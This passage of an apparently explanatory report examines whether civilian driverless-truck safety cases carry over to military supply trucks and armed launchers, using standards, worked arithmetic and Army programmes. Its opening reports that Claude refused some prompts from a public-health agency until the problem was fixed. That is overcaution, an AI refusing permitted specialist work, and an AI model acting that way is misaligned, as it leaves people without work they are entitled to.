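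Restrictions built in by training are stronger, so a buyer may distrust them. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Behaviour suited to the general public had interfered with a specialist's work, as a truck that stops for everyone would interfere with a convoy.

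The presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling deployed models without approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. This protects a military operation if a supplier changes its mind, but it would also delay a supplier that found a dangerous fault and wanted to ground the trucks at once.

Contracts could remove part of this conflict by separating permission from evidence. The army would keep the right to any lawful use, and the supplier would list the uses its evidence covers. For any other use, the army would have to produce its own evidence, or a named official would have to accept the risk, as MIL-STD-882E already provides. A truck developer worried about untested uses could accept these terms. They probably would not have satisfied Anthropic, which objected to domestic surveillance on principle and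 said it would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians.

### Scrutiny without publication

One proposed remedy is to give independent assessors security clearances so that they can see the test results and training data. They would report to a parliament or an inspector general instead of the programme. Minor lists lessons that weapons reviewers could take from other kinds of regulation, including independent bodies, reviewers from several disciplines, and an automatic new review when evidence of harm appears. But few people have both the clearance and the knowledge of machine learning, and many of those who do have worked for the armed forces or their suppliers.

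Assessors also need suppliers to be candid. Anthropic's petition warned that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier that signs the clause and openly states the limits of its evidence has given no grounds for exclusion. But a supplier that fears punishment may still disclose less, so assessors should have a right to the raw test results as well as the supplier's account of them.

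Shared test protocols would require less of governments, because allies could agree on how to test a recogniser without exchanging results. The protocol could require testers to count errors separately for cars, farm machines and ambulances, report how many of each were in the test, and repeat the whole set after every retraining. A country that imports the tank-hunting munition could then run the protocol on its own farm machines without seeing any training data. Developers might tune the recogniser to the protocol, so testers would have to keep the test images secret and replace them regularly.

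Confidential incident reporting has the best record elsewhere. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate's draft defence bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI. The House version was less specific, and it was uncertain whether the draft would pass.

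Pooling reports between allies would help most with rare faults. Suppose that a particular software fault makes a truck fail once in 50,000 hours, that five armies each drive 20,000 hours a year, and that engineers investigate only after a second failure, because a single one could be chance. One army has about a 6% chance of seeing two or more such failures in a year, compared with 59% for all five if they pool their reports.

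This works for trucks because somebody is usually there to notice the failure. If a munition mistakes a tractor for a tank fifty kilometres behind the front, the unit that launched it may record a destroyed tank. A repository that relies on operators' reports would omit the errors that kill civilians, unless the armed forces also investigated strikes and accepted evidence from people on the ground.

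## One driving system on the road, in a supply convoy and armed

An assessor with access to all the evidence would still have to work through the safety case claim by claim. Suppose a freight company has a complete safety case for a driverless truck on public roads. An army buys the same driving system for an unarmed supply truck that will carry fuel and food along gravel tracks in a war zone. A year later, the army mounts a missile launcher on the truck and adds a learned recogniser that identifies enemy tanks and fires at them without further action by an operator. The table shows whether to keep, retest or drop each of six claims for each military use. All of the truck's figures are invented.

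| Claim | Basis on public roads | Unarmed supply truck | Armed truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer detects its own faults | Self-tests at every start, at least once a day | Keep, with daily restarts | Retest for interference from the new equipment |
| The brakes stop the truck in time | It stops from 50 km/h in 23 metres, and the limit is 30 | Retest on gravel; it passes only up to 43 km/h | Retest with the launcher fitted |
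| The sensors detect people | Camera and lidar together miss at most one person in 10,000 | Retest on soldiers; drop for driving with the lidar off | Retest in launch smoke; drop for driving with the lidar off |
| The truck reaches a safe state | It pulls onto the shoulder and stops | Drop | Drop |
| Remote help is available | An operator answers over the mobile network | Drop | Drop |
| Overall risk is acceptable | At most one collision with a person in 10 million km | Drop | Drop |

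### From the highway to the supply route

The fault-detection claim carries over best, because it depends on the chips and the monitoring program and hardly at all on the truck's surroundings. It also relies on an unstated assumption that the truck restarts regularly, because the backup computer tests itself only at startup. Daily restarts are enough, but if the truck runs for a week without one, nobody may notice a dead backup until the main computer fails too.

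The army needs a new estimate of how often faults occur. According to *New Design for Reliability (DfR) Needs and Strategies* (2019), passenger cars are typically in use for at most 5% of the day, or 72 minutes, while autonomous military vehicles could reach 95%. At those rates, a part designed to last 10,000 hours would last almost 23 years in the car and just over 14 months in the military vehicle. Freight trucks already work long days, so the gap is smaller for a part made for trucks.

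The army can retest a truck's braking in an afternoon. A truck travelling at speed v covers vt + v²/2a before it stops, where t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s² on dry asphalt, the truck stops from 50 km/h in 23 metres. If gravel halves the deceleration, it needs 39 metres. A claim that the truck stops within 30 metres would then hold only if the army limited it to 43 km/h on gravel, which would also make it an easier target.

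Detecting people is harder to retest. Soldiers crouch, lie down and wear camouflage, so the army needs new recordings. It may also have to do without a sensor such as lidar or radar. Luber and Navas point out that both emit signals that an enemy can detect, target or jam, and that units near the enemy sometimes have to stop emitting. They also consider both sensors, combined with cameras, necessary for safe driving on roads.

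Suppose the camera alone fails to detect one person in 100. If the truck meets a person every 1,000 km and hits everyone it fails to detect, switching off the lidar raises the rate from 1 to 100 collisions per 10 million km. If the lidar is off for a tenth of the distance, the rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or about 11. Retesting would not make the original claim true for the stretches driven without lidar. The army would have to slow the truck and make a weaker claim, or keep people off the route.

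The safe-state claim fails for a different reason. The army can still claim that the truck is able to pull over and stop, but not that stopping makes it safe, because a stopped truck may be in more danger than a moving one during an ambush.

Remote help depends on a radio link, and testing cannot establish that an enemy will leave the link alone. If each truck requests help once every 2,000 km on average, ten trucks on a 200 km route will make an average of one request per trip, with a 63% chance of at least one. On a narrow track, a truck waiting for an answer blocks everything behind it. Losing the link matters most in difficult places. Frederick (2024), in *A Safety Reasoning Copilot Design for Future Uncrewed Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, notes that direct human control is still the expected way to keep uncrewed vehicles safe at intersections or on congested terrain. The army can test how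 the truck behaves without a link, but those tests would support a new claim in the safety case.

The claim about overall risk no longer holds either, because two of the claims supporting it have failed and a third is weaker. Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide again whether to accept it, as MIL-STD-882E requires in the United States.

### What the launcher adds

Adding the launcher calls into question even the safety claims that had held until then. It draws power, shakes the truck when it fires and may interfere with the electronics, so the army has to check again that the computer detects its own faults. Its weight lengthens the stopping distance where the brakes set the limit, but makes little difference on gravel, where the tyres' grip does. A high launcher could also make the truck easier to tip over. If the truck stops, an enemy could now capture live missiles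 as well. The remote link that used to help when the driving system couldn't handle a situation now has to carry the order to call off an attack.

The larger problem is that the safety case for an armed truck needs claims that the road case never contained. CNAS (2021) lists functions that software can perform in an engagement, including acquiring, tracking, identifying and prioritising potential targets, timing the shot and guiding the weapon to the target. A freight truck performs none of these functions against a target, and it has made no decisions to fire, however many kilometres it has driven. In the 3/n rule, n is therefore zero, so the driving record puts no upper limit on how often the truck would fire at the wrong thing.

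If the developers reuse the driving system's vehicle detector in the armed version, its existing test results may not show whether it can tell a tank from a combine harvester, even though it has processed millions of vehicles. The driving system has to avoid both, so its testers could reasonably have labelled both "large vehicle" and marked either answer as correct. A detector that scores 99.9% on that test might do no better than a coin toss at telling the two apart.

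Range is another obstacle. On a camera with a 30-degree field of view and an image 2,000 pixels wide, a tank three metres wide covers about 115 pixels at 100 metres, a typical distance for driving decisions. At two kilometres, where a missile crew would want to recognise the tank, it covers about six pixels.

A few driving results are less useful for the armed system than they look. The localiser's tests measure how accurately it estimates the truck's heading, which the launcher also needs. An error of half a degree hardly matters to a truck that continually corrects its course from its view of the track, but over two kilometres it puts the aim off by 17 metres. The pedestrian detector could help keep bystanders away from the launcher's exhaust, which would support a claim about safe launching but would not establish who is standing beside the target.

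Arming the vehicle may even require changes to its wiring. *Deterministic & Modular Architecture for Embedded Vehicle Systems* (2023) explains that many weapon functions on Army vehicles need a guaranteed maximum delay for each message, which traditional Ethernet networks cannot provide. For example, if a cease-fire order usually arrives in five milliseconds but takes half a second when the network is busy with camera data, it may arrive after the missile has launched.

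### Army programmes built on commercial software

Several American programmes each resemble one of these stages. The easiest move is from public roads to the roads of a military base. In May 2026 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, launched ROADS, a $30 million prize challenge for self-driving technology that DIU (2026) describes as "consumer-proven". Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that five teams went on to test at Fort Benning and Fort Hood.

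One member of those teams, the freight company Gatik, had already hired outside assessors to check its civilian safety case against UL 4600, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Gatik enlists Edge Case Research and TÜV SÜD to assess safety case* (2024). The Army is still repeating a lot of work. At Fort Benning, people first drive the vehicles around the base to build maps. Every vehicle must then pass tests with a safety driver before it may run with nobody aboard. The routes leave out the airfield, the ammunition supply points and the tactical compounds, which keeps the new operational design domain close to the old one. The companies are reusing vehicles and software on paved roads in peacetime, but they still have to produce local evidence.

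The Army has worked on robotic supply trucks for years, with limited results. In 2017 it began fitting robotic kits to its Palletized Load System trucks so that several could follow one with a driver. Its current programme, ATV-S, also converts existing trucks. The Army gave prototype contracts to three companies in December 2023 and later kept two of them, Carnegie Robotics and Forterra. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that the Army has now chosen Carnegie Robotics and that a unit should receive prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027. The choice did not settle whether the trucks are safe, and an Army general quoted by Janes listed final testing and full materiel release, the Army's formal approval to issue equipment to soldiers, among the remaining steps.

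People in the field disagree about how far highway experience helps off the road. A C4ISRNET opinion piece, *What commercial autonomous technology can do for US Army modernization* (2023), describes American highways as so unpredictable that they are "on par with what Army vehicles must contend with". In Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*, an Army official told reporters that industry is "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy", and that the trials until then had taken place on trails and unimproved roads. Both could be right about unpredictability, because the surprises on a highway are about what other drivers will do, and a highway driving record contains little about soft ground or rubble.

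Kodiak's military work shows how different a demonstration is from a finished transfer. The company's account of that work is headed "Highway to off-road driving in two weeks". But according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Moves on Self-Driving Battlefield Vehicles With Award*, the Army contract behind it allowed one year for adapting the existing software to Army uses and a second for putting it into off-road vehicles.

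Kodiak also has a project close to the armed stage. EVMagz's *Kodiak AI and General Dynamics Land Systems Partner* reports that the two companies have put Kodiak's driving system on a commercial Ford F-600 chassis that carries Leonidas, a microwave weapon against drones. The companies' statement in ASDNews (2026) credits the commercial platform with "reducing technical risk". This is plausible for the engine and axles, but Leonidas works by disabling electronics, and the truck depends on electronics to steer. A stray pulse could upset the main and backup computers at once, and no freight company has had a reason to test for that. A Forterra executive quoted in FW MAG's *Forterra selected for Infantry Last Tactical Mile program* said that getting two systems to work as one is "still measured in months of real testing".

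The Army is contracting separately for weapon integration on a family of autonomous missile launchers. The U.S. Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026) announced that contract in August, with separate awards for other components to follow.

### Papers on automotive safety for Army vehicles

Engineers have been proposing the reuse of automotive safety work for about a decade. In *Automotive Smart Vehicles & Functional Safety Applied to DoD Ground Vehicles*, LaRue, Tasky and colleagues (2017) argued that convoys and leader-follower trucks need the same technologies as new cars, so the Pentagon could save time and money by combining components already certified to ISO safety standards. A companion paper, *Smart Vehicles, Automotive Cyber Security & Software Safety* (Chhawri, Tarnutzer and colleagues, 2017), made a similar case for cybersecurity,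 on the grounds that cars and military vehicles have comparable internal networks. Both papers presented the work of FEV, an engineering company that sold such methods.

The 2017 proposal relied on the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which applied only to vehicles of up to 3,500 kg, as Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape (2020) point out in *Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles*. An Army supply truck weighs several times as much. The 2018 edition covers heavier vehicles, but convoys raise another problem. *Functional Safety for Cooperative Systems* (2013) observes that engineers traditionally apply ISO 26262 to one vehicle at a time. Under that approach, the radio link between two trucks lies outside the system under analysis and can't count as a backup, even though a truck that follows another by radio depends on it. Civilian engineers have since started to address this problem.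 Mikula and Famfulík (2026), in *Functional Safety-Oriented Risk Analysis of Heavy Vehicle Platooning*, apply the standard's risk analysis to the links between heavy trucks in a convoy.

Later proposals are more modest. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* covers only electrical and electronic systems and acknowledges that the two standards' risk levels do not directly correspond. A supplier therefore cannot use a lookup table to convert an ASIL D rating into a military criticality index. It can give military engineers the analyses behind the rating, and they then assign their own.

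Frank Fratrik, who runs the defence division of Edge Case Research, writes in *Model-Based Systems Engineering* that the parts that sense, steer and brake very commonly come off the shelf, while the parts that perceive, predict and plan often come from research projects and are much less mature. The worked example has the same split, with the computer and brakes on one side and the detection of people on the other.

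Fratrik also explains why programmes redo the safety analysis more than once. At first a safety driver sits in the vehicle. Later, observers watch from outside with an emergency stop button and everybody else keeps away. After that, the programme relies on the vehicle to detect obstacles and stop, and eventually to steer around them. When the driver leaves, engineers have to find every hazard that was controlled by the driver pressing the stop button and check whether the new measure is an adequate replacement. Hazard analyses can run to thousands of lines, so Fratrik wants software to trace those links. The modelling tools he reviewed had built-in support for ISO 26262 but none for the hazard tracking that MIL-STD-882E requires, so his team had to build its own.

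Road standards may not be the best civilian source for a truck that seldom uses roads. In *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, Kumar and Bagalwadi (2025) adapt SOTIF to off-highway machines and combine it with standards for earth-moving equipment and industrial electronics. Fratrik draws a similar lesson from mining, where driverless haul trucks work in a zone closed to people. An army could fence off a depot in the same way, but not a supply route.

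### Military hours as civilian evidence

Suppose the army later sells its operating experience back to the freight company, which wants to count the military hours towards a civilian approval. The arithmetic looks surprisingly favourable. In the earlier operational profiles, only clear roads took up a larger share of the freight company's time than the army's, 90% against 30%. After 1,000 military hours without a failure, the ceiling on the failure rate is 3 per 1,000 hours for the army and three times that, 9, for the freight company. In the other direction, the same number of freight hours gave the army a ceiling of 120 per 1,000 hours.

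A record of harder driving is better evidence about easier driving than the reverse, but this depends on what "clear roads" means. If the freight company spends 40% of its time in dense traffic and the army only 0.5%, the factor is 80 and the ceiling 240. The military record may include no school buses, roadworks or drivers merging at 110 km/h, in which case it sets no ceiling.

The driving record is also short. Forterra reports more than 400,000 miles on 100 vehicles in ten countries, according to Army Recognition's *US Army to test first autonomous AMPV prototype by 2026*, and that total includes commercial driving. Even with no crashes in those miles, the 3/n rule would only put an upper limit of 7.5 per million miles on the crash rate, about four times the human rate in the RAND study.

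Some military driving was also supervised. The programme's manager said in Defense News' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles* that a safety observer followed every robotic combat vehicle during a 2022 exercise at Fort Hood. Hours driven this way support a claim about the vehicle and observer together, but a civilian authority would want to know about the vehicle alone.

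According to UL Standards & Engagement, the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers of driverless trucks for interstate commerce to have a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. Military records could hardly show this, because they contain no data on human drivers on the same highways for comparison.

Individual claims are more likely to transfer. If the trucks lost both satellite navigation and radio contact 500 times in exercises and came to a controlled stop each time, the developer could be 95% confident that they fail to do so less than 0.6% of the time. A freight company could use that result for tunnels and network failures, after checking that the software is the same and that the signal losses were similar. Evidence about vibration and dust could transfer in the same way.

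Helen Monkhouse, chief engineer for functional safety at the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, suggests in *Automotive and defence can learn from each other* (2025) that civilian transport may come to benefit from military automated vehicles as it did from GPS. GPS is her only example, though, and it works in much the same way for every user, whereas a driving system's performance depends on where it drives.

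### What civilian developers could borrow

Monkhouse argues more broadly that both sectors face the same gap in responsibility. As software takes more of the decisions, the design team has less control over what a vehicle does and less insight into why. She asks how to protect engineers who must release systems that nobody can fully analyse or test. The two sectors approach this differently. Car makers change their products often and in small steps, and regulators have traditionally approved a car if it performs well in tests. Defence platforms can stay in service for decades, and in highly regulated industries such as aerospace, authorities examine much more closely how engineers got their results and how they will maintain the system. Monkhouse thinks this attention to the whole life of a product suits vehicles whose software changes from week to week.

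She also notes that people who work with military vehicles usually have extensive training, while anyone can ride in a robotaxi. This counts against copying safety measures directly from one setting to the other, because a measure that relies on every soldier in the convoy having practised it will fail among pedestrians who have never heard of it.

Testing against an active opponent is probably the easiest military practice for civilian developers to borrow, because driverless trucks have civilian opponents too. A cargo thief who learns that a truck stops for anybody in the road needs no technical skill to stop it. UL 4600 already prompts developers to consider such abuse, but they can respond with a desk analysis. A test in which a team has a week, a small budget and orders to stop the truck and open the trailer would be more convincing. The civilian remedy would differ, because an army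 may want its truck to drive on when someone blocks the way, which no civilian authority could accept. The freight company would have to rely on stronger locks and a quick call to the police.

Requiring a named person to accept each serious remaining risk would partly answer Monkhouse's question about engineers. If an executive had to sign for these risks, as military officials do, the engineer would be responsible for describing them honestly and the executive for deciding whether to accept them. However, the military also requires a representative of the future users to agree to the larger risks, and this would be hard to reproduce. Soldiers belong to the organisation that accepts the risk on their behalf, whereas a cyclist has no such connection with a freight company. An executive's signature would show who made the decision, but only a public authority could reasonably make it for the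 cyclist.

In 2016, Anderson suggested that people working out how to test civilian systems such as self-driving cars should study the military's legal review of weapons. He called it one of the most developed ways of testing complex systems that brings law and technology together, since Pentagon lawyers conduct it with technical specialists. Military lawyers, he said, could also learn from technology companies how they test for reliability. And since the armed forces were going to adapt civilian vehicles anyway, he thought they should follow what civilian regulators were asking of those vehicles.

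Such a review might have caught Waymo's problem with school buses before it led to a recall. A lawyer would have asked what each state requires of a driver behind a stopped school bus, and an engineer would have turned the answers into tests.

Anderson's case has weakened in some respects since he made it, because UL 4600 and the United Nations regulation now give civilian reviewers structured arguments of their own. States also keep most weapons reviews secret, so a car maker can study the published procedures but cannot see whether they catch mistakes. Without that evidence, it can still judge the idea of having lawyers and engineers work together, but not the claim that the Pentagon does it well.

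The most serious objection to borrowing concerns the level of risk. Monkhouse expects people to accept military AI that saves lives on the battlefield even if risks remain, but warns that a single high-profile failure could turn the public against a civilian project. The difference has a rational basis as well as an emotional one. In 2018 a senior Pentagon official, Michael Griffin, attributed 52% of casualties in combat zones to deliveries of food, fuel and other supplies, according to the South China Morning Post. Taking the driver out of a convoy can therefore save many lives, even if the truck drives worse than a person would. Suppose a driverless truck kills ten times as many people outside the vehicle as one with a driver:

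| Deaths per million trips | Crew | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy with drivers | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| Driverless convoy | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Highway trucks with drivers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Driverless highway trucks | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The same truck reduces deaths by four-fifths in the war zone and increases them almost sevenfold on the highway. The army's method for deciding to field it could be sound, but a civilian authority would make a serious mistake if it used that method with the army's threshold.

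The military decision is also open to doubt, because the driverless convoy spares 100 soldiers but kills 18 more people outside the trucks, some of whom would be civilians living along the route. An official would have signed off on that risk with the agreement of a soldier representing the users, but nobody would have asked those civilians.
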